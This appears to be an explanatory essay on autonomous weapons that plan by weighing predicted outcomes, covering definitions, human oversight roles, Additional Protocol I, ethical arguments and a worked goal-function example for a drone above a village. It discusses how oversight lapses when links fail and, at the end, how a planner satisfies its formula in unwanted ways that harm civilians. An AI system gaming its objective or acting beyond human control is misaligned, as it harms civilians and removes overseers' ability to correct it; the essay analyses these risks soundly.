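# Goal-directed scenario planning in autonomous military systems and the limits of human oversight

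## What planning means in an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980, and Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts more than twenty states that adopted it after the US Navy did. Weapons of this sort fire when a sensor reading fits a stored pattern. Some engineers propose a weapon that would instead use goal-directed planning, which means predicting the possible results of its actions and choosing the course that best serves goals that people have set. Critics answer that such a machine would take over judgements that people must make, and that nobody could properly supervise it or answer for it.

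Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, shares this core definition and describes the mechanism in more detail. Once a person activates the weapon, it uses force whenever sensor readings such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature fit a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user therefore cannot know beforehand exactly what the weapon will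 hit, when or where.

In the official sense, "autonomous" means that no person picks the individual target. The term doesn't specify how the machine selects it, and a weapon can qualify without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does.

### Reacting, following a plan, and planning

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to attack), is a good example of a machine that reacts. It searches for enemy air-defence radars and dives on one that is transmitting. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, concludes that the last human decision is the decision to launch. The manufacturer disputes this, and told Saxon in 2015 that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets and that its current systems have no such loitering mode, although its publicity described the Harpy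 as detecting and destroying radars autonomously.

A cruise missile on a conventional mission follows a fixed plan. It may steer itself all the way to a distant target, but a human chain of command has already identified, selected and approved that target. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it steers itself or locks on to a target that somebody has already chosen.

A planning weapon would compare predicted futures with a goal. Its designers would give it an aim and a way of scoring outcomes, and it would work out the actions itself instead of following an instruction such as "attack whatever transmits" or "fly to these coordinates". Saxon reserves the word "autonomous" for something close to this, a self-directed system that chooses its behaviour to reach a goal humans have set, and calls a fully preprogrammed machine "automatic". By that stricter definition, many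 weapons that officially count as autonomous are only automatic, which is one reason people in this debate so often misunderstand each other.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop a missile launcher. The drone finds the launcher passing through a village, while the radio link to the drone's operator is failing. The drone can strike now, follow the launcher and strike later, or return to base. A machine built like the Harpy would attack if the launcher gave off the right signal, even in a village, and would otherwise keep circling. A missile on a fixed plan would hit the spot where the launcher stood when the staff planned the mission. Only the drone that plans can compare the three options, and it needs a good deal of machinery to do so.

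### The planning loop

The machinery runs as a loop.

1. Sense. Cameras, radar and radio receivers deliver raw readings.
2. Estimate the situation. Software turns the readings into a world model, the system's internal description of its surroundings. Here it would contain a launcher moving along a street, houses on both sides, an unknown number of people inside them, and a link that keeps dropping out.
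3. Propose courses of action. A course of action is a sequence of actions that the system treats as one option. "Follow at a distance, wait for open road, strike" is a single course of action with three parts.
4. Predict results. The system runs the world model forward under each option, as far as its planning horizon, the limit of how far ahead it looks. One option has many possible results. If the drone follows, the launcher may leave the village, or stop and fire from it, or disappear under a roof.
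5. Value them. A goal function, a formula that combines military aims with legal and ethical ones, gives each predicted outcome a value.
6. Act. The system carries out the option with the best overall value.
7. Check. It compares what happens with what it predicted. If the launcher turns into a schoolyard, the estimate is out of date and the loop starts again.

This order broadly follows a proposal by Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO, who want the goal function to encode the values of legislators and commanders. The order differs from what soldiers call the "kill chain", which the Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes as a series of functions (finding and tracking a target, ranking it against others, timing the shot, guiding the munition) that ends with an attack. A weapon can automate every one of these functions without evaluating whether to attack. A planning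 loop can end with the drone flying home, which is much of its appeal to engineers.

An error can occur at any step, and one made early in the loop carries undetected into the later steps. If the estimate omits the people in the houses, the prediction will contain no deaths, and even a well-written goal function will then give a high value to an immediate strike.

### Where people stand

People write the goal before the loop begins, and they could still take over later steps once it is running. At the valuing step, an officer could rank the options by personally judging the predicted results instead of using a formula. Before the action step, a commander could approve or veto the software's top-ranked option. During the checking step, an operator could monitor the results and abort. Elands and colleagues provide for both veto and abort in their scheme. The system explains its chosen course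 of action to the commander before executing it, then supplies running estimates of how well the mission is going.

These arrangements are usually described with three labels. With a human "in the loop", a person has to make the decision to attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can proceed alone while a person watches and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody intervening. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. It adds that writers often use the many terms for human control interchangeably.

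Elands and colleagues object to the labels "in", "on" and "out of the loop" because they suggest exactly one human, who either is or is not part of a single, unspecified control loop. Real operations involve several people in different roles. In the village case, a government has set rules for the use of force, a commander has written the order, an analyst has identified the launcher, engineers have decided what the prediction software leaves out, and an operator holds a veto. When the radio fails, only the operator loses the ability to intervene. Calling the drone "out of the loop" from then on is accurate for the operator but overlooks the other people's roles.

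An older dispute among lawyers involves the same confusion. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that humans are never really out of the loop, because they decide when and where to deploy a weapon and what parameters to build into it. Saxon replies that humans are effectively out of the loop once the weapon reacts too fast for anyone to intervene. Both positions can be right, because Schmitt and Thurnher use "the loop" to mean the whole process of preparing an attack, while Saxon uses it to mean the few seconds in which the weapon fires.

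A person may also make the decision without having the information behind it. Saxon interviewed a Dutch air force colonel about the F-35 fighter, whose software combines readings from many sensors and shows the pilot a single picture of what is approaching. "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," the colonel said, and was glad to be spared the work. The pilot still presses the button, so the aircraft counts as "in the loop", but the software now makes the estimate the pilot acts on.

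A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which the Pentagon updated in 2023, addressed the failing radio link. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. In the village, the operator had already selected the launcher, so the rule would not stop the drone from striking it. The operator might not want the strike now that the launcher is between houses, but the drone no longer has a way to check with them.

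### Planning at headquarters

Most military planning software runs at headquarters rather than on a weapon. Sari describes three examples. The Pentagon's Project Maven applies image recognition to video and satellite pictures to detect and track objects. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. Lattice, from the US company Anduril, merges data from many sensors into one shared picture. Lawyers call these decision-support systems. They produce assessments and recommendations, and a person makes at least one decision between their output and any use of force. An autonomous weapon uses force itself, so the legal rules on weapons apply to it. A headquarters also has far more computing power and data than a drone can carry.

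The distinction is clear when the software's output goes to people, but less clear when the software assigns tasks to weapons. Anduril advertises Lattice as a way to speed up attacks by connecting thousands of sensors and "effectors", a trade term that includes weapons. Saxon describes SoSITE, a US research programme of the 2010s in which one crewed aircraft would command a swarm of armed drones. The software would plan the engagement and select and program the weapons, and the pilot would receive only limited information before deciding to attack. The programme's backers classed it as semi-autonomous, but Saxon found it hard to distinguish from a fully autonomous system.

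The planner from the village case could instead run at headquarters, leaving the drone with only a camera and a target profile. The headquarters software compares striking, following and returning. It chooses a strike at the next crossroads and sends the drone a profile and a location, and an officer confirms with a click. The drone is as simple as a Harpy and the software never fires anything, but together they carry out goal-directed planning with lethal results. For the ICRC, software that feeds a weapon does not create an autonomous weapon where there is a human decision-maker. Whether this system counts as one therefore depends on whether the officer's click is a decision, which cannot be determined from an organisational chart. The planner could equally be a conventional search program or a language-model agent, which is a large language model with tools and memory that let it pursue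 a goal over many steps.

### What is in use in late 2026

Most autonomous weapons in service are still reactive. The ICRC found that, as of March 2026, armed forces typically used them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present, and that a human operator supervised almost all of them in real time. It also found that these limits were loosening as militaries invested in swarms, AI for targeting and "offensive" loitering munitions. By August an ICRC official was warning of use in "broader environments", according to Al-Monitor's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026). The heads of the ICRC and the United Nations also said that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines that target humans autonomously.

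Two cases from Ukraine suggest that machines have already crossed this line, or come very near it. In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker confirmed a battlefield test from about two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that the test killed at least two soldiers and quotes the manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats the test as a one-off and adds the caution "if true", which is fair because the account comes from a company that sells drones.

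The evidence for the other case is better. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators directed the drone to that station and that it selected its own target in the final stretch of flight. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them. These findings come from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who examined the wreckage. In other Russian drones, investigators found a commercial Nvidia computing module worth a few hundred dollars, no antenna for remote control, and unencrypted code that listed the kinds of object the system would attack.

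Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, called the drone "fully autonomous", the strongest available label. But the operators chose the place and the type of target, and the drone chose only which object of that type to hit. A lawyer could argue that the tanks at one petrol station are a "target group" that an operator had selected, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous in Pentagon terms. Under the ICRC's definition it looks autonomous, because nobody picked the individual tank. Under either definition, the drone matched images to a category. Nothing in the published findings suggests that it predicted what an explosion would do to people nearby, or that it could have turned back to avoid harming them.

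On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The Pentagon has approved the command's mission, plans to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027, and wants an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, although according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if legislation does not pass. The mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers, and it does not require that these systems plan.

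No public evidence shows any fielded weapon doing open-ended planning, which means devising its own courses of action, predicting their wider consequences and weighing those against a goal. Sari's survey, which comes closest to addressing the point, finds automation at every stage of targeting but no existing system that automates the whole of target selection. Sari expects weapons for the foreseeable future to handle only narrow tasks late in the targeting process, such as matching an object to a profile. Armed forces do not publish their software, so an undisclosed exception is possible. Narrower planning does exist. Drones find their own routes, and Saxon cites research on teams of unmanned boats in which each vessel, before taking on a task, accounts for the tasks that might come next for the team. These systems predict positions and timings, whereas the drone above the village would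 also have to predict what happens to the people in the houses.

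## Whether a weapon should weigh the consequences of its actions

The drone above the village can spare the people in the houses only if a person or a machine predicts that a strike would kill them. Supporters of goal-directed planning want the drone itself to make that prediction and act on it. Their four main arguments are based on the limits of rules, the demands of the law, the failings of soldiers and the loss of radio contact.

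### Where fixed rules run out

A weapon that does not weigh outcomes needs rules. Armed forces already write them for people, in the form of rules of engagement, which are orders on when and against whom a force may use weapons. Elands and colleagues see advantages in building such rules into a machine, because people can read them and can usually tell when the machine has broken one. But they think that rules alone are not enough:

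1. A weapon that follows only rules needs a rule for every situation it may meet, and nobody can feasibly write them all.
2. In some situations two rules conflict, and only a comparison of outcomes can settle which should give way.
3. So a weapon that acts alone should compare the outcomes of its options.

In the village, the rule "stop the launcher before it fires" conflicts with the rule "do not strike near homes". If a programmer always gave the second rule priority, the drone would not strike even while the launcher fired on a crowded town.

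The international relations scholar Christian Enemark agrees that rules cannot settle every case. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee in 2023, he describes dilemmas in which following a rule and breaking it both end badly, and cases in which a good soldier disobeys because the rule itself is wrong. Enemark concludes that a person should decide. His two premises support that conclusion as well as they support letting a weapon weigh consequences, since they show only that something besides rules must settle hard cases, and human judgement is one candidate.

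Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot exercise moral judgement. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) lays out their reasoning in two premises. The first is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce that judgement to a code, meaning a complete list of principles. The second is that nobody can do this because, as the philosopher John McDowell wrote in 1979, cases will always turn up in which applying the code mechanically seems wrong. If this is right, it counts against goal functions as much as against rulebooks, since a formula is also a code.

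The usual reply is that a machine can infer principles from large numbers of sample cases, without a programmer spelling them out. Philosophical Disquisitions described this as a promising technique in 2015. Most AI systems now learn this way, including the large language models that answer people's moral questions every day, so the first premise looks weak. But nobody can read learned principles the way an officer reads a rule of engagement, so the machine loses the transparency that made rules attractive.

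Someone also has to choose the values a weapon would apply. Bellaby (2021) points out in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that a machine would need very different instructions depending on whether it followed Kant's absolute duties, a utilitarian sum of harms and benefits, or the just war tradition. Bellaby adds that even the law that grew out of just war theory is arguably not detailed enough to program. Elands and colleagues would leave the choice to legislators, who would still have to agree on one.

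### What the law requires people to foresee

The main legal rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty known as Additional Protocol I. Article 51(5)(b), the rule of proportionality, forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 adds precautions.

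| Provision | What the attacker must do | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, not only in attacks | Keep the drone from crashing into a house when its link fails |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Confirm that the vehicle is a launcher |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimise civilian harm | Use a smaller warhead, or wait for open road |
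| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack expected to cause excessive harm | Do not strike if too many people would die |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that it would break these rules | Break off when a bus pulls up |
| 57(3) | Among targets that offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians least | Hit the launcher's fuel depot instead, if that would help as much |

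The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty. An Israeli military speaker, giving a personal view at a roundtable (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021), said it was widely accepted that customary law also requires certain precautions, but that states disagree about their exact scope.

"Expected" refers to what the attacker could foresee when deciding, which lawyers judge by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available. A commander who checked carefully and reasonably believed that a house was empty does not break the rule if a family was hiding in the cellar, but one who expected a massacre breaks it even if everyone survives. The word does not mean a probability-weighted average, as it does in mathematics. A strike certain to kill five civilians and a strike with a one-in-ten chance of killing fifty both average five deaths, but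 the treaty doesn't specify whether commanders should treat them alike. It also sets no number at which harm becomes excessive.

Supporters of planning weapons can build an argument on these rules:

1. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, and it obliges attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be of this kind.
2. Nobody can obey these rules without predicting what an attack will do.
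3. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its target without further human action.
4. So the weapon must predict what its attack will do.

The objection is that these duties fall on people. Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the treaty, the Swiss delegation complained that this wording might burden junior officers with responsibilities that belong to high command, but most delegations wanted one provision that also covered officers in close combat. The dispute was about which people owed the duty, so a commander might fulfil it before launch by predicting what the weapon will do and holding it back if the prediction is unclear.

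The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that the duty doesn't have to involve human judgement. In his view, Article 57 prescribes an analysis that a machine may one day perform as well as a person or better, and the standard should be the "best application possible" of the law, not the best that humans can manage. In 2019 Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, similarly saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". The ICRC disagrees, holding that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements, and that any AI they use must enable them to do so. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) supports the ICRC, arguing that the law's frameworks assume human capacities and limitations. Jensen found no consensus among states.

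Neither reading establishes that a weapon should weigh the consequences of its actions. If the ICRC is right, a machine's forecast cannot replace the human judgement that the law requires. If Jensen is right, the law permits a machine to do the analysis but doesn't require it to when a person already has. In an example Jensen borrows from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, an F-16 pilot bombs a target through bad weather without seeing it or doing any legal analysis. A targeting team that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb. Such attacks are routine, so armed forces already separate assessing an attack's consequences from releasing the weapon.

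Even if the law allowed a machine to judge proportionality, the machine might not be able to. Enemark argues that proportionality is not "moral arithmetic", because there is no common scale for weighing a human life against a military objective. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen quotes, suggests that the law may be deliberately vague so that commanders can respond to context and others can challenge their decisions later. A learning system needs precisely labelled examples of proportionate attacks, and he doubts that such labels can exist. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki replies, also in Jensen's account, that the "reasonable military commander" standard is a product of legal history, and that lawyers could develop a different one for machines.

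Weighing the consequences of a strike involves two tasks, and the objection is strong against only the second. The first is to estimate how many people the blast will probably kill, which is a factual question that armed forces already use software to answer. The second is to judge whether that number is excessive, which is a question of value. A machine could be good at estimating deaths and still have no standing to make that judgment.

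### Fear, anger and the record of soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could one day treat civilians more humanely than soldiers do, because soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge, which machines need not have. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* gives six reasons to expect this. A machine doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It may have better sensors than people have. It can lack emotions that cloud judgement. It can avoid the habit of fitting new information to old beliefs under stress, which probably contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources before it shoots. It can also monitor the soldiers it works with and report their crimes.

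Arkin supports the first premise with a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property needlessly, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. When asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would.

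These figures are good evidence that people fail, but they don't cover machines, and Arkin concedes that it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. The unsolved problems he lists include telling combatants from civilians and putting the laws of war into a form a machine can reason with. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) reaches the suitably modest conclusion that there are strong moral reasons to continue the research and not to ban the weapons yet.

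Even if Arkin is right, his argument favours machines in general, not planning machines in particular. A landmine, which cannot plan, also feels no anger. Only the first of his six reasons comes close to addressing foresight, and a weapon could follow the rule "hold fire when unsure" without predicting any consequences.

Enemark objects to comparing machines with soldiers, because the comparison is based on how soldiers have behaved rather than how they might behave with better training. If soldiers behaved worse in future, worse machines would become acceptable too. Weapons that caused less unjust harm in each incident could also cause more harm in total, by making armed conflict more frequent or escalating it faster than people can follow.

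Human feeling sometimes restrains soldiers as well. In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, the philosopher István Zárdai (2023) describes a US patrol in Afghanistan that was expecting an ambush. The local people sent out a child, who kept looking towards the soldiers while tending livestock. The soldiers could have treated the child as a combatant gathering information, but they did not shoot. Zárdai thinks compassion probably explains their restraint. A planning weapon would also have held fire if its goal function gave the child's life enough weight, but somebody would first have had to think of such cases, or of a value that covers them.

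Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second objection, which applies even if a machine always chose as a good soldier would, as Arkin hopes. They argue that the machine still would not act for moral reasons, and just war theory requires those who fight to act for the right reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions tests this objection with invented numbers. In its example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a wrong target 20% of the time, because people are slow and make mistakes in the field, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over a thousand attacks, choosing the soldier would mean 150 more wrongful ones. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that a large enough gap could outweigh their objection, so it is a strong reason against such weapons rather than an absolute bar.

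Others entirely reject the objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for moral reasons. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) points out that real soldiers may act for bad reasons, and argues that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to troops who will only probably act for a right one. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also finds the objection unsound. Whether or not it is sound, it applies equally to a weapon without foresight, such as the Harpy, which has no moral reasons for diving on a radar. It is therefore an objection to autonomy in general, and doesn't settle whether an autonomous weapon is better with foresight or without.

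The objection from dignity is different, because planning may strengthen it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, set out the principle that only people should make decisions about the life, bodily integrity and property of others in war. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that the wrong arises because soldiers accept that other humans may target them, and machines are not part of that agreement. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* adds that these machines have no conception of the value of life or of the horrors of a violent death.

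*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, calls the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. An artillery crew that shells a map reference shows the people there no more individual respect than a drone would. This is a serious difficulty for the objection that autonomous weapons disrespect the people they target. But a planning weapon, unlike a shell, gives each person a weight in a calculation. Commanders also compare lives with military advantage, so any affront must lie in having the comparison made by something that does not understand what a death is. Better accuracy would not answer that complaint, but its defenders still have to explain how many additional deaths they would accept to have humans make the comparison.

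### A weapon out of contact

The last argument starts from the failing radio link.

1. Enemies jam radio links, and links also fail by themselves.
2. After contact ends, a lawful attack can become unlawful, for example because a bus pulls up beside the target.
3. A weapon that cannot foresee what this change means will attack anyway.
4. So a weapon out of contact must either foresee consequences or act blindly.

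This problem already arises with existing weapons. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy loitering munition, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, so a commander's forecast at launch may have to hold for that long. Enemark notes that the Harpy's flight time and area are limited, but that it apparently has no feature to make it hold off when people come close to the radar it is attacking. Jensen argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on either outside information or evidence it gathers itself.

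Jensen also accepts that some attacks cannot be called off once they begin. He quotes the analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that this has been true since the first human threw a rock in anger. The comparison suits a shell, which lands before much can change, better than a loitering munition, which can circle for hours, long enough for the forecast to go out of date.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a weapon must either foresee the consequences of its actions or act blindly. The philosopher Susanne Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, described an alternative in 2018. A conscientious commander can use the weapon only where it is able to recognise conditions that are sufficient for a permissible attack, so it doesn't have to "strategize and reason about entire missions". On an empty stretch of sea, recognising a warship may be enough. The commander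 could also shorten the flight, or have the weapon return whenever it loses contact. Humans make these decisions in advance, but a drone under such limits would probably have to let the launcher in the village escape.

Planning also creates its own uncertainty, and Zárdai's case against it starts there. Zárdai argues that an ordinary machine is defined by its behaviour, while an autonomous agent is defined by the objectives it pursues. Because such an agent learns and adjusts its behaviour to reach its goal, even its designers often cannot predict what it will do. That matters little for a chess program or a factory robot, which has few goals and limited means. A drone that can only strike, follow or return is fairly close to the chess program. However, a commander who lost contact with a swarm ordered to "end missile fire from this province" would know its goal but not its next action.

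Zárdai then argues that nobody should build autonomous agents to fight, whether or not they have humanlike capacities such as having values, feeling empathy and understanding blame. An agent that lacks these capacities cannot answer for a killing and so should not decide on one. An agent that has them would be able to suffer and care about its own future, so it would be cruel to make it only to send it to war. Zárdai makes exceptions for machines whose targets a human operator confirms, and for places arranged so that non-combatants and allies cannot come to harm.

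The first half of the dilemma assumes that whatever selects the target must itself be able to take the blame, but a commander might take it instead. Bellaby holds that people remain responsible, but for actions they can neither control nor reasonably predict. Other writers conclude that in such cases no person can fairly answer for the harm, a problem known as the responsibility gap. The second half depends on Zárdai's assumption that a machine with all the other capacities would also have conscious experience. Someone who thinks a machine could judge well and feel nothing will not accept that assumption. The point about unpredictability doesn't depend on either half, and engineers can make a weapon more predictable by giving it fewer options.

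### From "someone" to "the weapon"

The fact that someone must foresee the consequences of an attack does not imply that the weapon must, though the arguments from law and from lost contact both infer this. Similarly, a hospital that requires someone to check every dose does not thereby require the syringe to do it. Four further premises would make the inference valid.

1. No person can foresee enough, either before launch or while contact lasts.
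2. Holding back, by keeping the weapon at home or recalling it when contact fails, would be worse than letting it decide.
3. The weapon predicts well enough in exactly these conditions, and does better than a simple instruction to break off.
4. People may rely on the machine's verdict that the harm is acceptable, and not only on its estimate of how much harm there will be.

The second premise has to come from military need or from a duty to protect the people whom the launcher threatens, because the law does not supply it. Articles 51 and 57 forbid certain attacks but never require one, so a drone that returns without attacking complies with both. The duty to protect may still be very strong in a particular case.

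The first and third premises are in tension. The situations a commander is least able to foresee tend to be ones the designers didn't foresee either, and for which a learned system has the fewest similar training examples. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that unexpected battlefield changes disrupt such systems, and that adversarial testing has exposed bizarre errors a human operator would easily catch. Both premises can still be true when the surprise is an ordinary event. A commander cannot know at launch that a bus will stop beside the launcher at 14:10, but a camera can recognise a bus. The case for onboard foresight is strongest for common events at unpredictable times, and much weaker for unusual events.

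The fourth premise is the most disputed, because it hands the machine the question of value as well as the question of fact.

### Prediction for restraint only

A middle position does not rely on the fourth premise. The weapon may predict harm in order to hold fire, but it may not use a prediction to justify an attack. A person first authorises an attack on a specific target within a set area and time. The weapon then forecasts the harm and stops if the forecast exceeds a limit that people have set. A full planner, by contrast, attacks whenever attacking has the best overall value.

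Under the restricted rule, a weapon can carry out only attacks that people have authorised. A bad forecast can stop a justified attack, or fail to stop a wrong one that a person had approved, but it cannot add a new one. This at least partly answers several of the objections. A person has made the decision to kill, the unpredictability that worries Zárdai is limited to whether the weapon holds back, and few people would mind if a machine spared them without a moral reason. The rule also fits Article 57(2)(b), which requires attackers to cancel attacks when circumstances change.

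Two existing proposals resemble the middle position. Arkin's ethical governor is software that blocks any proposed attack that breaks stored rules. Elands and colleagues mention the option of hard-coding some rules as a "red line" around their planner. They expect this to make the planner's choices less optimal but easier to understand and trust. Even with those rules, their planner could still choose to attack because attacking had the highest value, which the middle position rules out.

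The protection is less secure than the logic suggests. It depends on people authorising the same attacks with the forecast as they would without it. An officer who trusts the software may approve a strike near houses they would otherwise have refused, and Enemark warns of this kind of excessive trust. The forecast can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If the drone's sensors miss the people indoors, F is false and the strike goes ahead. A stricter version would require positive evidence that nobody is there, but a drone that followed it would hardly ever fire in a village. An enemy who understood this would park launchers beside houses, and every launcher the drone spared could kill people elsewhere.

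The line between restraint and planning is also hard to draw. If the drone postpones its strike until the launcher reaches open road, it is comparing outcomes, but only to do less harm in an attack that a person has approved. Switching to the fuel depot would be a new attack unless the person had authorised that too. If a commander authorises fifty targets across a province and lets the weapon choose among them by predicted harm, the weapon is planning again, even though a person has approved every strike.

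## Writing the goal as a formula

A planning weapon uses its goal function to compare outcomes that differ in kind, such as a destroyed launcher and a dead villager. In 2019, Elands and colleagues at TNO proposed a way to write this function. They want the weapon to make the decision that qualified people would make in the same situation if they had enough time and the relevant information.

Their everyday example is a self-driving car. The passenger wants to arrive soon and in comfort, while society wants safe roads and clean air. The goal function gives each aim a weight, and the car picks the route and driving style with the best total. The car drives differently if the weights or the traffic change.

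### Who writes what

The proposal divides the work for a weapon among several groups of people.

1. Legislators write an ethical goal function. It puts society's legal and ethical values, including the laws of war, into mathematical form, preferably for every kind of operation.
2. The government and the military authorities set the strategic goals and rules of engagement for a particular mission.
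3. The commander writes a mission goal function, which adds the military aims and must comply with everything above it.
4. The machine searches for the course of action with the best value. It may never change the function.

The manufacturer tests the system before use. If something unlawful happens, a court decides whether the manufacturer, the commander or someone else was at fault.

Elands and colleagues think writing the goal as a formula would improve on current practice, in which commanders describe their goals in words and staffs often end up measuring effort, such as the number of sorties flown or bombs dropped. With a formula, they would have to state how each effect serves the goal. The formula would also separate what the machine should achieve from how it achieves it. In conventional software, the manufacturer's programmers often embed the objective in the code, where it is hard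 to update. Under their proposal, legislators would write the ethical part of the formula, and courts, allies and campaigners could read it. Commanders would face less moral pressure during combat, because others would have settled the dilemmas beforehand.

The scheme makes an exception when no ethical goal function exists at the start of a mission. The commander may then write the ethical part too, under time pressure, and legislators evaluate it later. This leaves the hardest choices to the officer the scheme was supposed to relieve of them.

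### The village in numbers

Suppose the drone's function awards 100 points for destroying the launcher and subtracts *w* points for each civilian death. Somebody has to choose *w*, the weight given to a civilian life. The probabilities below are invented.

| Course of action | Chance of destroying the launcher | Chance of killing five civilians | Average value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
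| Strike now | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 − *w* | −5*w* |
| Follow, strike later | 0.6 | 0.02 | 60 − 0.1*w* | −5*w* |
| Return to base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An immediate strike earns 100 points nine times out of ten, or 90 on average. It also has a one-in-five chance of causing five deaths, an average of one death, which subtracts *w* points. Its expected score is therefore 90 − *w*. The same calculation gives 60 − 0.1*w* for following.

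If the drone picks the option with the best average result, or expected value, it strikes now when *w* is below about 33, follows the launcher when *w* is between 33 and 600, and goes home when *w* is higher. The village, the sensors and the forecast are the same in all three cases. A civilian life is worth a third of a launcher at the lower boundary and six launchers at the upper one.

Instead of averaging the outcomes, the designer could choose a rule that Elands and colleagues also mention, which is to pick the option with the least bad worst case. A missile that misses the launcher can still hit a house, so the worst result of either attack is five deaths and an intact launcher. Under this rule, the drone returns to base for any positive *w*, even a *w* of 1, where averaging would make it strike immediately.

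Both rules have drawbacks. The worst-case rule ignores likelihood, so it scores the two attacks equally even though one is ten times more likely to kill. A drone using it would rarely attack near people. The averaging rule treats a few certain deaths and a small chance of many as equal if the averages match, and the law of proportionality does not settle whether it should. The moral decision depends on both the weight and the rule, so an officer who knew only that the drone "values civilian life highly" could not predict what it would do.

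The drone's choice also depends on which deaths the formula counts. Returning scores zero because the formula leaves out what the launcher does next. Suppose a surviving launcher has an even chance of killing ten people in a nearby town, and the formula counts those deaths too. Average deaths are then 1.5 for striking now, 2.1 for following and 5 for returning. Under the averaging rule, the drone would strike immediately whatever the value of *w*, and a higher weight on civilian life would only widen that option's lead.

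### Satisfying the formula in an unwanted way

A planner working as designed searches for the highest score and gives no weight to anything the formula omits. The village formula counts deaths but not injuries, so burning twenty people without killing them does not lower a plan's score. Destroying the village's only well doesn't lower it either, if the deaths from thirst come after the planning horizon.

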